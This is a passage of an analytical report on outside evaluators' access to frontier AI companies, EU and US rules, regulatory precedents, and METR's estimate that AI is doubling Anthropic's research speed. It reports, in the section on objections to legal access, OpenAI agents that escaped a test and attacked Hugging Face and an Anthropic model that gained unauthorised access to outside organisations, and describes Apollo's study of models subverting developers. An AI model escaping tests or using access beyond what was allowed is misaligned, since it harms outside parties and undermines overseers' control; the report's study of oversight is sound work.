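The letter gives the AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that companies could adopt. The standard permits a fee that does not depend on the findings, so it is compatible with both METR's model and Apollo's. But it also requires funding that could continue after an unwelcome report, which is harder for an evaluator paid by the company to secure unless someone else guarantees the next contract.

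On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that a team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. No nonprofit evaluator could raise that much soon, and the investment would largely address Gyges's complaint about small teams. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the technology. Whether it meets the letter's first condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

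Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October. Six people from METR have it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and the company cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside the company can repeat a test that relies on private data, so a second evaluator with the same access would be a useful check on the first.

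### Where the access falls short

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which was stronger. To Mowshowitz, this looked like a retreat.

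OpenAI gives assessors access to "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The long list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. But an assessor whose access depends on an agreed task has to ask before following a suspicion from one project to another, whereas an employee doing a risk assessment does not.

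Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage they will see "selected" models and "relevant" training data. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess.

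OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information supports a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful in principle but will be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing fact about an AI company's training methods is usually also confidential. Apollo can at least explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

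Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for this, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. But conversations are valuable because people mention things that nobody has written down, and the rule lets OpenAI decide whether those things become public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This puts some pressure on OpenAI, much as METR's right to disclose redactions does on Anthropic.

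Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well be useful, but it is closer to consultancy than to the outside scrutiny that Amodei and Altman promised. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

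METR has more freedom within its task. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things out and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, using versions of the model from different points in training and the records of OpenAI's monitoring. It also expects to assess the monitoring itself separately. In the first phase, however, the alignment assessment covers only that one run. This may be enough to find a serious fault in how OpenAI trains its models, but it could not verify a promise to slow down, because an evaluator who sees only one training run cannot tell whether the company has started another.

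## The case for access required by law

OpenAI can decline to renew its current agreement with METR. Some people conclude that no private agreement can provide a real check on an AI company while the company chooses its assessor and can end the agreement. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* describes evaluators as "subordinate" to the companies because they cannot work without access that the companies control.

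Henry Papadatos, who directs the AI safety nonprofit SaferAI, said in September 2026 that what the companies were doing was good but "only based on their goodwill", which he thought was not sufficient (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). OpenAI had just offered a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents to the public. Papadatos was talking about transparency, but evaluators' access depends on goodwill too. A company has the least reason to show goodwill when a finding could delay a valuable product, which is when the public most needs to hear the finding.

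### What advocates want

The proposal has four parts, and a country could adopt some of them without the others. The central part would give a public authority, or an assessor acting for it, a legal right to demand documents, models and interviews, and to punish a company that refused. This would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can end METR's access at will. It might not help forecasters, because the authority may keep what it learns to itself.

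A third party could also assign the assessors, so that a company can't pick a lenient one or replace a strict one. Assessors who want more work would then have to please the third party instead of the company. This is an improvement only if the third party wants accurate findings.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests paying for assessments from a common fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors, much as in a scheme researchers tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

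Koivula and Tlaie want the companies to set up this fund themselves, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company could therefore stop paying, which only a compulsory levy would prevent. Their precedent is the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection system, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. The TÜV is some evidence that an industry can build sound inspection by itself. But a boiler explosion wrecked the owner's building, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company.

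The remaining part is legal protection for researchers who test models uninvited. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review which found that none of seven leading developers offered these researchers comprehensive protection. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research, so people who tried to get round a model's safeguards to study them risked losing their accounts or being sued. The brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for one in March 2024.

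A safe harbour would be the cheapest of these changes, since it needs neither a fund nor a body to assign assessors. It would help forecasters who rely on tests of public models, but would give them no information about unreleased ones. Companies could offer it voluntarily, as many software firms do for people who look for security flaws, but they could later withdraw it.

### What the law provides

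The main Western rules and testing bodies differ a good deal in what they can make a company do.

| Rule or body | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand information and access to models, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model | Binding, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation before release and access for some researchers afterwards | Voluntary to sign |
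| UK AI Security Institute | Government tests of models that companies agree to share | Voluntary for companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Federal tests under agreements with companies | Voluntary for companies |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents, and disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part | Binding, but does not make companies hire an outside auditor |

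An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes broadly the same approach as SB 53.

The AI Act goes furthest. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, or to check whether the provider is obeying the law when the documents the Office has requested are not enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every level of access that the provider gives its employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers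 did.

The Commission also chooses the outside experts who test on its behalf, though a company may object to a choice. It can hold an open call, use a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel. It must consider any ownership, staff or resources that an expert shares with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For the largest companies, 3 percent would be billions of euros.

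These provisions put two parts of the proposal, the right to information and the assignment of assessors, into binding law. But they give the rights to the Commission, so METR, Epoch AI or a university cannot use Article 92 to demand anything.

The Code of Practice is weaker. A company may show that it complies with the Act in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta did not. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides for evaluators to have "adequate access", including access to a model's activations and gradients and to versions with few safeguards, "as appropriate". The company being tested therefore makes the first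 judgement about how much access is enough.

Under the Code, the company also appoints its own evaluator. It can go without one if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exception is reasonable when there are few evaluators, but it gives a company little reason to help the field grow.

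Researchers get better terms after a model is released. Signatories promise free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that Stanford HAI wants, except that the company chooses which applicants get access.

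The European Commission began to use its powers quickly but mildly. It describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the tool it prefers to use first. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves.

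Britain has had good access without a legal power to require it. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that when Anthropic decided Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body allowed to judge its safety, and that it published an evaluation within a week. The EU waited longer for access to an Anthropic model, judging by the title of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). A company may well prefer to show its model to a skilled government team that cannot fine it. But under the British arrangement, another company, or Anthropic itself next time, can refuse access.

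In the United States, the White House's framework for AI companies was also voluntary in September 2026, and officials favoured letting the industry find ways to police itself. In October, however, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents. Such demands can uncover records of past failures, but they cannot replace regular testing.

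### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. Advocates of such schemes often cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

Federal rules require a plant's owner to give these resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. The owner must also make sure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks for it. Unlike OpenAI's assessors, the inspectors can pursue a suspicion across the plant without first agreeing a task. If they find a violation, the NRC can fine the owner, order changes or suspend the plant's licence.

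The NRC also tries to stop its inspectors from growing too close to the plants. It has normally limited an inspector to seven years at one site. It bars inspectors from owning shares in the companies it regulates, and its guidance restricts how much they may socialise with plant staff. Nuclear companies pay most of the agency's costs through compulsory fees, so no plant hires its own inspector.

Even so, this system has failed badly at least once. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The previous autumn, NRC staff had drafted an order that would have shut the plant for inspection by the end of December, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner the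 cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. Rotating the inspectors more often would not have helped, because they did not make the decision, so the people who receive inspectors' findings have to be independent too.

Nuclear inspectors can also compare a plant with its licence and with detailed technical rules, an advantage that no law could quickly give AI evaluators. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that access is necessary but that AI companies still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Nobody makes them disclose these as choices. An inspector with complete access might therefore establish only that a company had followed its own rules. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the choices every company has to make, so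 that regulators could at least compare the answers. The list would be useful even to outsiders with no access.

### Bank examiners and the Beim review

Amodei used bank supervision as his precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, had teams of examiners working inside them. The law entitled these examiners to see the banks' records, and no bank could send them away.

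In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed and found that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, looked for problems less aggressively than they could have, and been slow to press the banks about the problems they did find. He also found that employees were afraid to speak up, and that the organisation often watered down or delayed criticism for the sake of consensus. One interviewee said that examiners placed in a bank could begin to take its side within weeks.

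Part of the explanation was that the examiners still needed the banks' help, despite their legal authority. Banks knew far more about their own business than the examiners did, and some supervisors believed that being less confrontational would get them better information. An examiner with a legal right of access can force a company to hand over a document the examiner knows about, but that right is much less useful for finding out which documents to ask for. An examiner who has to ask the same managers for help every week also has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

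Beim's review covered one institution just after a disaster, when people were looking for faults. It did not compare resident examiners with similar off-site ones, so it can't show how much of the deference came from working inside the banks. But it is strong evidence that legal powers are not enough, because the New York Fed's examiners had the security that Gyges says METR lacks and still held back.

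Embedded AI evaluators would face the same pressure to defer that bank examiners did, whether a contract or a statute had placed them in the company. They rely on the company's engineers to explain systems that may have no full written description. Bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders had little chance to notice the deference before the crisis. METR is better placed in this respect because it publishes its conclusions. A law that gave AI evaluators stronger access but stopped them from publishing could make the problem worse.

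### Objections to legal access

Law is slow. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. By contrast, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access about a month after Amodei promised it. Legislators also have to set a law's scope before anyone knows where problems will arise, and the EU has already had this difficulty.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, and in the same summer an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says that the AI Office asked both companies for information because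 their voluntary disclosures were not enough. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly does not cover testing and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

Even on the Commission's reading, the Act may not cover a model that stays safely inside the company. Forecasters most want to know about these models, and METR has already examined some of them at four companies with the companies' consent. For now, voluntary access can therefore extend further than compulsory access does. Legislators could change this by covering internal use as well as sales. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called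 in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, though the call is not binding.

Expertise is scarce too. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit with the new powers had 36 staff a few days before those powers took effect. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 by 2030, and thinks qualified outside evaluators are scarcer still. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the supply further. The Commission would have to weigh METR's and Apollo's contracts with OpenAI before appointing either, and if it turned away everyone with recent industry contracts,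 it would lose many of the people who know how to do the work.

Governments can partly overcome this shortage. The UK's institute recruited enough skilled people to evaluate Mythos quickly, and the NRC staffs its own inspectorate. But both depend on steady public funding, and a legal power may not come with the staff to use it.

A legal scheme also gives politicians influence over the assessor. Tech Policy Press opposes relying on whichever chief executive is in charge, but argues that a federal review staffed by intelligence officials and influenced by technology companies would be no better. Curi reports that some White House officials already consider the safety evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. An administration that controlled the assignments could act on this view by appointing better evaluators, or by appointing friendlier ones and calling them more independent. Governments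 can put pressure on voluntary advisers too, but an evaluator with other sources of access and money can keep working after a minister turns against it. This is a good reason not to let one official choose every assessor, and to let private evaluators continue alongside the official ones.

Companies worry about leaks. Every additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods could reveal them, as could anyone who broke into that person's computer. The risk is real, though companies' own security is far from perfect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that experts believed determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models. The EU tries to limit the risk by checking its experts' security before appointing them and by binding them to confidentiality.

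That confidentiality protects the companies but limits what everyone else can learn. The EU's rules for appointed experts include no right to publish, so an expert who found that an unreleased model was far more capable than outsiders expected might be able to tell only the Commission. A law could require the authority to publish each assessment's main conclusions and the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR has already negotiated roughly those terms with Anthropic.

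## What inside access adds to a forecast

An expert who may report only to the European Commission could learn a great deal about an unreleased model without improving anyone else's forecasts. The benefit of access therefore depends on how much it improves the judgement of the person who has it and how much of that improvement they can pass on. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best available case for estimating both, because outsiders had been working on the same question with public data and Anthropic had already published its own answer.

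The question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on better AI. Almost every forecast of AI progress depends on the answer. If AI does a growing share of the research, progress may keep getting faster, and a forecaster who extends the old trend will predict each advance later than it happens.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the evidence it studied. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Besides staff numbers and interviews, the team studied measurements from reinforcement learning and from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also studied the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own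 analyses of the speedup, and Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

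One of the most useful things METR learned was when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. With these dates, METR could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. An outsider who dates progress by product launches places every advance too late and misses unreleased models.

### The estimate

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Most but not all of the team agreed with it, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

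The main evidence readers can see is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmark results. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The benchmark scores alone therefore could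 not establish a figure near two, and METR's confidence in it must rest partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

Access helped more with the causes of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, which outsiders could hardly have established. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80 percent figure is much less certain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

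Some inside evidence is poor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run, and the run may produce nothing useful.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers, who had private material from Anthropic, objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the company. METR's own tests had since shown the model's limits, and nobody had publicly reported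 that it had automated any key field.

### What the private data changed

Before the assessment, careful outsiders had seen signs of acceleration but could not tell whether it would last. Epoch AI had found from benchmark results that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a further acceleration might be starting at the company, but that it was too early to tell.

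The unreleased models made it easier to judge whether progress had sped up for good. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. The internal models released to staff after Mythos make this argument hard to maintain. They raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. The increase is small, but it matters a good deal to a forecaster, who should expect progress to return to its old rate after a single jump but to continue at a faster rate after a lasting change.

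The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of Greenblatt's range only just reaches the bottom of the range METR considers plausible, so his forecast was probably too low.

Mowshowitz thinks nobody should have been surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. But outsiders had some reason to discount such statements, because AI companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress. METR had no product to sell, so its agreement gave them evidence that another statement from Anthropic would not have.

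### Anthropic's public and private estimates

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate slightly under two and expressed more doubt. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

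Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the value implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. The public sentence may have been literally true, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high is a partial defence. But a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a speedup of 1.3 or 1.5. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic reported only that its estimate was below two, leaving out both the number and its own doubts about it. An outsider could not have discovered this from the public report.

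Here the public got the full benefit of METR's access because METR was able to publish the comparison, which it did about three months after the original statement.

### What Anthropic removed

Much less of the other evidence reached the public. The unpublished material includes most of what METR had found most informative, such as key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much the company's training methods have improved) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

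Forecasters would especially want the evidence on bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is more useful for forecasting 2027 than the doubled rate is, because it concerns whether the increase will continue. Sceptics might suspect that computing power or the time needed for large experiments will soon limit progress. METR saw Anthropic's evidence on such limits but can't use it to show sceptics why they are wrong, and without that evidence they can't point out what METR overlooked. METR also published no forecasts for future models, although it had seen Anthropic's.

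Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up AI safely, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but defended the redactions with the company's stated reason, that the details could help competitors. METR did not endorse this reason, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

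The headline finding spread more easily than its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to broader work. Redactions make such simplification more likely, because readers who cannot examine the evidence have little to remember but the number.

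### OpenAI's published loss data

Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published internal data that companies normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives measurements of how well the company's models had learned to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use this measure to compare their progress and to inform shared safety standards.

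The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a long text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the logarithms and reverses the sign:

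log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI used a fixed set of text from its own code, which it had kept out of training. The table gives some of the post's values, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports them, and converts each into an average probability (a geometric mean) for the correct token.

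| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

METR needed no special access to analyse these figures. Two days after OpenAI's post, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The calculation excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. Readers who doubt the method can fit a different line to the same points.

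Others soon looked for faults, and Mowshowitz (2026) collects several of their doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, and may not have corrected for this. The amount of test text is also fairly small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the acceleration, but readers can at least debate whether they do.

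The factor of seven also does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more useful seven times as fast. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was much more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through reasoning and other training after pretraining. The recent decline in loss looks steep partly because the earlier one was so slow.

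The published results also left out things that METR could examine at Anthropic. Raschka would have liked to see the same results plotted against the computing power used in training. Without that, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. They also have to take the measurements on trust, because the test text is OpenAI's own code. OpenAI chose when to publish, and since the decline steepened in February, employees could have noticed it months before outsiders saw the data.

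### Publishing results without methods

OpenAI and Anthropic weighed similar concerns but decided differently. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" His remark is too harsh on Anthropic as a comparison of the companies' openness, since Anthropic had let METR study much more than 13 numbers, but it is fairer as a comparison of what other forecasters could use.

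Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspects that the unredacted METR report contains the equivalent loss figures for Anthropic's models. Calvin has no inside information, but the guess is plausible because METR saw pretraining measurements.

If Calvin is right, OpenAI's example weakens the case for withholding those particular figures. A loss figure shows competitors how far a company has got, but not how to get there, as a description of a new training method might. Anthropic could still object that knowing what is possible would encourage its rivals to work harder. But its stated concern about helping other developers accelerate applies much more strongly to methods than to results, and a company could publish results while keeping its methods secret.

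### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluations useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. The distinction in its title fits METR's assessment well, because the team had broad access but most of its best evidence stayed with Anthropic and METR.

A conclusion from a competent evaluator who has seen the data gives readers some evidence about what the data show, even when they can't see the data themselves. The strength of that evidence depends on the evaluator's competence and honesty, so readers need some way to judge both.

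Cotra thinks outside investigators should work like scientists, testing ideas about risk and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge difficult questions of interpretation for themselves. Heavy redaction can make a careless report look much like a careful one, so publishing more of the evidence would make it easier to tell which evaluators were competent, and harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

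Cotra also expects openness to help people outside the companies take part in setting safety standards. These outsiders would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from faster AI, so they might accept more delay for safety. They currently know too little about what happens inside the companies to argue on equal terms with the people who work there.

Cotra also argues that companies would learn from each other. Social and legal barriers make it hard for them to share detailed information privately, so they mostly learn about each other's work from publications. But Anthropic removes material from what it publishes because competitors could learn from it too, which may help them build more powerful models sooner.

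The risk of being copied is a weak reason to keep safety work secret, because a company that copies a rival's method of monitoring AI agents probably makes its own agents safer. It is a much stronger reason to withhold evidence about the speed of research, because a full explanation of why a company is moving faster may contain instructions for doing the same. Cotra's standard is therefore easier to meet when investigating an accident than when forecasting progress. METR's record so far fits this. In September, Cotra wrote of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack that a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine", although METR had not shared its prompts or code. METR could not have said the same about its assessment of Anthropic six weeks later.

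An evaluator that withholds evidence from readers can partly make up for it by publishing dated predictions. If METR had used what it knew about bottlenecks to publish probabilities for Anthropic's progress in 2027, readers could later have scored them without seeing the evidence. Such predictions might reveal something confidential, so Anthropic would probably have wanted a say in them.

### How accurate forecasters have been

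Predictions with set dates already provide some evidence about forecasters in general. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. The experts included specialists in each of these fields and people who studied existential risk more broadly. Most of the important questions concerned events decades away, but participants also answered questions that would be settled within a few years.

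By 2025 the institute could score a few dozen of these short-range questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Four questions were about scores on three AI benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On these four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were about 9 and 2 percent.

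Forecasters made a different kind of mistake in a later study by the institute. Around the beginning of 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when an AI model would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect this before 2030. Tests then showed that a model released in April 2025 had already reached that level. Correcting this error did not require access to a company's private data, because anyone with the right test could have run it on the public model.

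These results do not compare insiders with outsiders. The experts in the tournament had specialist training, but the institute did not select or score them by how much confidential information they had. Their advantage on AI questions may come only from knowing the field. There were also only four questions, and their answers were closely related, since faster progress in AI generally would make all four outcomes happen sooner. The institute's monthly panel includes people from industry, but many of its questions concern 2030 or later, so nobody can score those answers yet.

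A proper comparison would put the same questions to AI company employees, evaluators with access and well-informed outsiders, and keep their answers sealed until the outcomes were known. Researchers have come closer to this with stock analysts, whose forecasts they can check against companies' reported earnings. A study of AI forecasts would need the companies' cooperation, and their confidentiality rules might forbid employees to use the information whose value the study was meant to test.

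## Whether payment by AI companies changes findings

A company that agreed to join such a study might well offer to pay for it. METR would refuse the money, but Apollo Research would generally charge a market price. Nobody seems to have compared the findings of paid and unpaid evaluators on the same AI models. The best evidence from the AI field is a dispute over one mathematics benchmark. Researchers have measured the effect of payment more carefully for pollution auditors, rating agencies and drug trials.

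### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI created FrontierMath to measure how well AI models do hard mathematics. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. The problems have to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers could repeat the answers without solving them.

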